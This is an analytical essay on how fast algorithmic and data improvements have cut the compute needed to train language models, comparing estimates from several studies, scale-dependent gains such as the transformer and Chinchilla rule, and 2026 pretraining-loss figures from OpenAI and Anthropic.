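Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability. GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 31% and GPT-5 79%. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year.

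To find how much of that came from better algorithms, Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

The constant k measures how much capability rises with computing, and b covers everything else. Models within each generation of Meta's Llama shared algorithms and data, so k could be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within a generation. The average across three generations was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

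Other ways of analysing the same data gave very different answers.

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama models, progress among the most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from Llama models, progress among the most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models together | 2.7× to 3.5× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Regression on computing and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
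| Direct search for later models that used less computing | 10× | 2× to 400× |

Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which plays the same role as β in the earlier study. The main method gives 4× a year with k from Llama 2 alone and 20× with k from Llama 3.1 alone. If computing seems to add little capability, the calculation attributes more of the progress to algorithms. A reasonable central estimate is 6× a year, but these data cannot rule out 3× or 20×.

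### Catching up with earlier models

The direct search in the table's last row measures catch-up progress, the fall over time in the computing needed to match a capability that some model already has. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considered this the most intuitive approach and made it his main method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures their ability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each of several index levels, Scher identified the models that reached the level with less computing than any before them, and fitted a line to show how fast the minimum fell.

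The median level showed a gain of 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most came to about 60×. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba fit that range. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a gain of 40× a year. Taking other research into account, Scher expected a gain of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2× and 200×.

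One critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used enormous computing power to make up for weaker algorithms, so almost any later model of similar ability would look like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one level of the index, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computing power. The line for that level implies a gain of almost 30,000× a year, but the gap between the two models did not come from a week of algorithmic progress.

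Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but kept the objection that a method is unreliable if its results vary so much from one level to another. The exchange weakens the 60× estimate more than the 16× estimate, because an average is more sensitive to extreme values than a median. Scher and the critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and their forecasts for the next year were fairly close, at about 13× and 20×.

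### Why the estimates differ

The studies hold different kinds of performance fixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measures how much compute a model needs to predict ordinary text at a given level of accuracy, while the later studies measure how much it needs to reach a given score on test questions. Training on mathematics problems may greatly improve a model's test scores without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gains. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

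The studies also cover different stages of training. The 3× figure is for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark results also reflect post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* credits early reasoning models with a gain of roughly 10× on some benchmarks. If a gain of that size falls within a two-year dataset, it multiplies the yearly rate by about 3.2, raising 3× to almost 10×. Some of this gain overstates the reduction in total computing, because reasoning models use more computing when they run and published estimates often leave out post-training.

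A company matching an existing model can take shortcuts that the first developer could not, such as distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT with 3% of the computing. But someone had to train BERT first, so producing DistilBERT from nothing took 103% of BERT's computing. In catch-up estimates, this counts as a 33-fold gain, although distillation would not have helped anyone reach BERT's level first. Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out of their main calculation, but companies often do not say which models are distilled.

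All these estimates count better data as better algorithms. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages, whereas developers now select data carefully and use AI to write some of it. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not different enough to explain that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives another possible explanation, which is that a few changes save more computing as training runs grow. Under either explanation, a high rate of algorithmic progress is not evidence that researchers are steadily making major discoveries, so a forecaster can accept every figure in these studies and still think a missing insight is holding back AGI.

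Published estimates range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their error bars. After reviewing them, Ho gave a personal best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the value is between 2× and 50×, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### Which rate answers which question?

Forecasting when someone will first have enough effective compute for general intelligence requires the rate of progress at the frontier, including post-training. The closest estimates are Ho and colleagues' 6× and Ho's personal guess of 10×, which are not independent. The 3× figure better suits a forecast about pretraining alone, such as one that uses Cotra's anchors and assumes that developers train one huge model by existing methods. Catch-up rates are too high for either forecast because they include what later developers gain from the first model's existence.

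The assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the relative importance of the drivers more than it changes the date. The table shows how long it would take to close the 10,000× gap in the earlier illustration at four possible rates, if price-performance grows 1.5× a year and spending grows 3.5× a year.

| Gain from algorithms and data | Share from cheaper computing | Share from larger budgets | Share from algorithms and data | Years to close the gap |
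|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13× (with Whitfill's rough correction) | 23% | 70% | 7% | 5.2 |
| 3× | 15% | 45% | 40% | 3.3 |
| 6× | 12% | 36% | 52% | 2.7 |
| 10× | 10% | 32% | 58% | 2.3 |

Raising the yearly gain from algorithms and data from 3× to 10× brings the date forward by only one year, because hardware and spending are also growing quickly. The difference would be larger if the gap were wider or budgets stopped growing. Cheaper computing contributes less than larger budgets in every row. Algorithms and data contribute more than cheaper computing and larger budgets combined only if their yearly gain is above about 5.3×, and it is unclear from the evidence whether it is.

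Catch-up rates are the right ones for forecasting when a second developer could match an existing system. If the first general system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a gain of 20× a year would cut that to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, while a gain of 3× would cut it to about 3.3 × 10²⁶. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3× to 60× a year and concludes that any legal limit on training compute would have to fall over time to keep covering equally dangerous models.

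When a general system becomes cheap enough to use depends on the price of running a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen by 5× to 10× a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5× to 6.8× for the algorithmic part. If running the first general system cost 100 times as much as employing the people it could replace, prices falling at 5× to 10× a year would make it competitive in two to three years.

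## Do better algorithms depend on bigger computers?

The calculations so far have multiplied computing by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing in every training run. Some algorithms save a larger proportion in larger runs, so they are worth much more to a company with a big budget than to one with a small budget. Researchers may also need a lot of computing to discover a better algorithm, whether or not it saves a larger proportion in larger runs.

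### Gains that small tests could not find

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT team led by Hans Gundlach tried to work out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and his co-authors estimated for language models up to 2023. The team took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss.

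Most of the gains were small. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer's main calculation, rather than after, gave a 1.87× gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the formula that determines a unit's output) gave 1.17×. Newer schedules for changing the size of each training step saved less than 5%.

These tests also overstated the components' combined effect. Multiplying the separate results for four components gave 3.55×, but putting back the older versions of all four at once made a difference of only 1.33×. The team suggests that an old part works worse in a modern system than in the system it was built for, much as a Model T engine would in a modern car.

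At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The team added estimates from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four gains come to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

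### Two curves with different slopes

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each, where C is training compute in FLOP:

**LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 ÷ C^0.067**

**Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 ÷ C^0.093**

Ten times more computing removes 14% of the LSTM's avoidable loss (the part above 1.9) but 19% of the transformer's. To match a transformer trained with an amount of computing C, an LSTM needs computing proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain, which is the ratio of these two amounts, therefore grows as C^0.39. It is about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in computing multiplies it by about 2.4.

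A second change also matters more in larger runs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing between a bigger model and more data. Under this rule, a run with 100 times more computing should use a model 29 times larger but only 3.5 times more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the same increase should go to a model about 8 times larger and about 12 times more data. By the MIT team's formula, correcting the rule saves almost no computing at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the amount needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level the team used for 2023. Extending the formula to 10²⁶ FLOP gives a factor of about 130, but this is untested because nobody would now train a model that size by the old rule.

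Extrapolated to 2023, the gains since 2012 are as follows.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose gain is the same at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. Better data or many small improvements could explain the remaining factor of about 6.5 needed to reach 22,000×.

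The size of the transformer's gain is very uncertain, although there is better evidence that the gain grows with compute. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485× or about 36,000×, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years finding the best settings for large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. An earlier study on speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers, but an earlier one on machine translation found little difference.

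The two changes in the table may not be the only ones whose gains grow with scale. The MIT team treated the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which it grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at only 10²⁰. Researchers are still finding such methods. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests several changes to the transformer whose gains increase with scale, and the best reaches 1.55× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

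Gains can also shrink as computing grows. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out poor training data helps when computing is scarce, but that with enough computing it is best not to filter. Nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning changes with computing. That gain probably depends on scale, since the method needs a fairly good base model.

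### How one invention looks like yearly progress

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, a single invention can look like a steady stream of them. Suppose someone invents a new method in year 0 and nobody improves it afterwards. Its gain over the old method is √(C ÷ 10¹⁶), and training budgets quadruple every year. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Year | Training compute | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method |
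|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100× |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²² | 200× |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 6.4 × 10²³ | 400× |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 800× |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,600× |

Two analysts can correctly measure different rates of algorithmic progress from the same models if they use different reference methods. Comparing each year's model with the old method shows algorithmic efficiency doubling every year, while comparing it with the new method shows no progress after year 0. In the MIT team's example, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary transformers.

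Forethought removed this effect by holding computing fixed, using figures from the first version of the MIT paper. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the actual growth in computing, but about every 13 months with computing held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of that slower progress still came from the transformer.

### What small models gained

Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original's size. They separated improvements that help at every scale from those that help only with a lot of computing. Three that help at every scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5×: layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals; the newer encoding of word order that the MIT team also tested; and FlashAttention, which does the same calculation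 while moving less data in memory. FlashAttention leaves the number of operations unchanged, so its part of the 3.5× must be a saving in time, not in FLOP.

The 2025 preprint *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that the improvements that were supposed to need scale did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse. One of these was multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It seemed unimportant when it appeared in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on models too small to run short of memory.

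Josephson contrasts the 3.5× gain with a gain of 10× to 50× for the transformer at large scale, and suggests that advances of this kind account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The team measured the 3.5× on its own model but took the 10× to 50× from other research, so its tests do not show the transformer's advantage growing with scale. They do support the narrower point that an improvement can be valuable in a large model even if it has no visible effect in a small one.

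Small models have still improved a great deal. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes reports that nanochat, a recent training program, can produce a small language model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving consists of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the program to its chips and 8× from better data. If the hardware figure is right, everything else improved about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9× a year, without larger training runs. None of this improvement came from adopting the transformer, which GPT-2 already used.

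### Does it take a big computer to find a better algorithm?

Josephson also concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. Barnett (2025) tested this more directly in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated the total computing used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including those trained for ablations. He also recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was.

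| Innovation | Year | FLOP used in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla's rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible if no researcher could use more than a fixed amount of hardware. About half needed no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. About half would also have been possible if total operations had been capped at the number used to train GPT-2.

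The hardware cap is less strict than it sounds, because researchers can run the same chips for longer. At full speed, eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about an hour and a half, and the Chinchilla experiments in about five months. The cap would therefore have delayed Chinchilla more than prevented it. But some innovations need many chips at once. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, but several of these were ways of spreading one training run over hundreds or thousands of chips, which is hard to test on eight.

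Barnett's figures conflict with Josephson's conclusion most clearly over the transformer, Josephson's main example. Its inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips. This was possible because a method can gain from scale and still be clearly better in small tests. The MIT team's curves put the transformer about 6× ahead at 10¹⁵ FLOP, far less compute than its inventors used.

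Chinchilla fits Josephson's conclusion much better. Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected Kaplan's rule until 2022 because the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took a series of expensive runs. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. If so, a company needs large experiments partly to reject ideas that work only in small tests.

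Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whereas Josephson weights them by how much computing they save. Half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress, depending mostly on whether that half includes the transformer, which Barnett's cap does not exclude.

Barnett's totals also understate the computing that research used. They leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, later tests that confirmed it in larger models, and anything companies have kept secret. Nor do the totals show the minimum needed, because researchers with less computing would probably have used it more carefully.

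The experiments are also growing: among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the total per innovation rose by 2.5× a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, so a cap on computing that would have allowed half of past innovations could block most future ones. But training compute for leading models has grown by more than 4× a year, so these published experiments have been shrinking relative to the largest training runs.

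Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading laboratory, far more than independent researchers have. Both points are consistent with Barnett's data. Most discoveries do not seem to need a full-sized training run, but a growing number need more computing power than a university department can buy.

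More computing can also make a good idea easier to recognise. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so easily that researchers could hardly miss the advantage. In 2017, they had to build one fairly well to see this clearly. On this view, cheaper computing replaces some of the skill that discovery would otherwise require.

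### DeepSeek's efficient training run

DeepSeek-V3 shows how these two kinds of dependence can combine. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market under US export controls. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million hours, eleven times as many, on the more powerful H100. Josephson attributes the saving to the mixture-of-experts design, arithmetic with less precise numbers, and multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model keeps in memory about earlier text.

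A company with limited hardware could therefore make up for much of the shortfall with better algorithms. But Josephson says the most important of these methods work best at large scale, so they would have helped a much smaller developer less. Developing them also took a lot of compute, which isn't counted in the hours for the final run. Barnett's list includes five innovations or validations from DeepSeek, and the published experiments for these five add up to about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 13,000 times what the transformer's inventors used.

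A more recent case is the American company Magic, which says it does not have the 100,000 chips of its largest rivals. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that its method matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computing, at a cost of about $0.5 million. Magic compared how well the models predicted text they had not seen, such as private code and new research papers. It trained models at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP to find the method's scaling curve. The largest cost about $4 million, so an organisation far smaller than Google or OpenAI can now find and test large improvements, but it still needs millions of dollars.

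### Davidson's reply about measurement

If past gains came largely from growing budgets, the past rate of algorithmic improvement may be a poor guide to how fast algorithms would improve if computing stayed constant. This is an objection to the idea that AI systems could speed up AI research by improving software alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection in principle but argues that the error is probably small, because AI companies measure their progress over short intervals.

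He gives an example with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with new algorithms. From the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms, the company calculates that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model:

**measured gain = 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3**

Part of this gain comes from the bigger budget. To remove it, the company should also train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose that the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model:

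**gain with constant computing = (2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5**

The company would then have slightly overstated its yearly gain. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of that gain came from the larger budget.

The short interval reduces the overstatement because last year's algorithms already include every older invention. Both the 2025 and the 2026 models are transformers, so the transformer's growing lead over LSTMs doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison can overstate only the gains from the past year's inventions, and only by the effect of one year's growth in computing.

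Davidson chose the numbers in his example, so it can't show that the effect is small in practice. The MIT team's curves allow a harder test. If a year's new algorithms depended on scale as strongly as the transformer did, with a gain that grows as C^0.39, tripling the computing would raise the gain by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for this would reduce a measured gain of 3.3× to about 2.2×. Over a period in which computing grew a thousandfold, the same slope would inflate the gain about 15-fold. Davidson's argument therefore holds for yearly measurements even under unfavourable assumptions, but not for estimates that compare models many years apart.

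Davidson's correction also depends on how companies measure progress, which he is guessing at. He asks them to publish the second calculation as well as the first. His correction covers only the value of a known algorithm. If researchers need larger experiments to find the next one, a fixed amount of computing power would slow them down, and neither figure would reflect that.

### Dividing a gain that needs both

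In the example where budgets quadrupled every year, effective compute grew about 410,000-fold in four years, compared with using the old method on the first year's budget. Larger budgets alone contributed a factor of 256, and the invention alone a factor of 100. The remaining factor of 16 required both. Shapley values would credit each with a factor of 4, but the entire factor of 16 would disappear if either were missing.

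The percentages in the earlier tables, including the 40% of growth attributed to algorithms and data at 3× a year, don't account for this shared part. This matters little in a forecast where budgets keep growing as before, because the shared part keeps growing too. It would matter if budgets stopped growing, because the measured rate of algorithmic progress would then fall even if researchers kept having ideas as often as they do now.

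The choice of base year also becomes more important. Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, when GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the 352-fold gain over LSTMs does not reduce them. Without that gain, the changes in the MIT team's table are worth about 10× in a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and would be worth about 340× in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP if the formula for correcting Kaplan's rule still holds there. That is a little under half of the 730-fold gain from tripling every year from 2020 to 2026. But most of the 340-fold gain depends on the assumption that the experts of 2020 would have kept following Kaplan's mistaken rule in enormous training runs. In Davidson's version of the question, they have two to five years to experiment, and they might well have found the mistake in that time, as DeepMind did in two.

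For the same reason, general intelligence may be missing both an insight and sufficient hardware, and the two explanations do not always compete. If the missing algorithm resembles the transformer, a small team could find it and immediately see that it was better, and large computers would then make it more valuable. If it resembles Chinchilla's correction, nobody will notice its advantage until someone can afford experiments at the right scale, so cheaper computing would lead to the insight sooner as well as provide the hardware.

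## Did more computing or better methods drive the leading companies' models?

Most measurements of how much computing and algorithms each contributed come from outsiders, who must estimate how much computing the leading companies used. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their own models. The figures suggest that better methods after pretraining produced most of OpenAI's gains from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's pretraining also improved suddenly in 2026, and the contributions of computing and methods are harder to separate for that year.

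### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that training a language model amounts to building a better compressor or predictor of text, and that progress on this one task explains much of the advance of AI. He supported the argument with the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, in predicting the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

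OpenAI expresses loss as log-perplexity:

**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)**

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's main figures for log loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Step-by-step reasoning does not lower the loss, so the figures describe only the base model.

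Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

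However, the earlier line averages two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out about a year apart, and then hardly changed. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The one large exception was GPT-4.5, a bigger model released in February 2025. So 2026 stands out partly because loss had changed so little in the years before it.

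### Why loss should fall more slowly over time

More computing reduces only the avoidable part of a model's loss, as in the MIT team's curves for LSTMs and transformers. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, that part shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's fall is smaller than the last and the curve should flatten. With the MIT team's exponent for transformers, 10× annual growth in effective compute removes 19% of the avoidable loss each year. An avoidable loss of 0.50 would fall by 0.10 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

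For the line to be 7.1 times as steep with the same exponent, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least 7.1 times as fast. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow about 137-fold a year. Ordinary budget growth can't produce that. Either OpenAI found a method with a better exponent, as the transformer had a better exponent than the LSTM, or it made several years of gains at once, or the measurements are misleading.

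### A breakthrough or a backlog?

The measurements may be unreliable. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because companies now train on more code, which would lower loss on code in particular. Ivanov tested this explanation in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models whose parameters anyone can download. Models that predicted new code well also predicted new web pages and other text well, so a focus on code probably doesn't explain much, at least in those models.

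Mowshowitz also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. Without a correction, the data would understate the progress between those two models. That would explain part of the plateau, but a change made in 2024 could not by itself cause a steep fall in 2026.

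The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an undramatic explanation. For about two years, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining. In March 2026 it had a model code-named Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ordinary research that had accumulated in the meantime, and then did progressively larger training runs on computing it already had. There was time for this, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but holds that any other explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

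The size of the fall fits this account. The steeper line in METR's fit drops by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. Loss would have dropped by the same amount before February if it had kept falling after GPT-4 at 0.04 a year, half its earlier pace. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, only matched GPT-4.5. If so, the first part of the fall returned loss to a level that OpenAI had reached a year earlier.

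If a backlog is the main cause, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. The internal model that METR left out of the fit has an even lower loss, so the fall has not ended, but one model is not enough to show whether the rate has changed. Pachocki expects progress to speed up instead, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. AI's own help with research may be another cause, and it would also make the fall last longer.

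Even if gw is right, the loss figures don't show whether computing or methods mattered more, because both lower the loss in the same way. Two years of research would have raised algorithmic efficiency, and the unused chips would have added physical computing.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published Anthropic's own loss curve and explained why he thinks loss is an incomplete measure. It also includes a comparison that better separates the effects of computing and methods. Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures are not directly comparable because each company tests its models on its own code, but models from the same company can be compared. Kaplan set the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks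 into one scale. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures he used. Epoch AI's own public scores for the same models are close to his.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Kaplan's score | Epoch AI's score (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

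The table works as a natural experiment on reasoning training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, but reinforcement learning taught o1 and o3 to reason, and they score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 did not have that training. It predicts text better by 0.028, more than a year's progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026, but scores only 10 points above GPT-4o. Reasoning training therefore raised scores more than a substantially better base model did.

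Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its updated version (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a reasoning mode, so other kinds of post-training seem to have helped as well.

Crediting the whole difference to algorithms would be wrong, because reinforcement learning also uses computing, and pretraining loss doesn't show how much. o3's lead over o1 could come from a better method or from more of the same training. Reasoning models also use far more computing to answer each question. The experiment compares a base model given reasoning training with a better base model that lacked it, but doesn't test reasoning training on the better model. That combination might improve performance by more than the two separate gains added together, because reinforcement learning works better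 when the base model already gets some answers right.

Ivanov measured how much progress happens outside pretraining in a larger group of models. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and predicted each one's score from two things:

**capability = a − b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)**

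The constant c is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well, as measured by perplexity. It was 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

Better base models can account for only about half of the progress in these models. Bigger pretraining runs account for less than that, because base models also improve through better data and better architectures. Part of the other half may come from distillation, which would not help a company at the frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. For a time, a much larger share of OpenAI's progress came from outside pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 152 with little change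 in loss.

Pretraining methods can improve even when the loss stays flat, because a company can use a more efficient method to reach the same loss with a smaller and cheaper model. If OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, its loss curve would not show the improvement.

### Did reasoning training change the pace twice?

If reasoning training was worth so much, progress should have sped up when companies adopted it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a speedup. The best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. The date of a speedup is hard to estimate from so few leading models, so the gap between April and September is not strong evidence against reasoning training as the cause.

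Anthropic's progress sped up later, near the end of 2025. Many people attributed this to AI systems doing part of the company's research, but the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist disagrees in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 speedup was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar that year. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, at different times, and nostalgebraist asks why the second doubling should need a different cause from the first. On this view, Anthropic's progress sped up later because the company adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

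The timing is a problem for this view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a reasoning mode, and in Epoch AI's data it scored about 7.5 points higher than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months earlier. This view can be right only if Anthropic began such training on a small scale and expanded it greatly later that year. This is possible, but outsiders can't confirm it, because METR had to redact its account of what else contributed.

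In its assessment of Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's change of pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of computing as a bottleneck, which holds that extra research effort barely helps unless computing also grows faster. If computing and methods each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and the rate of progress then doubled while computing grew at the same rate as before, computing's share would have dropped to a quarter.

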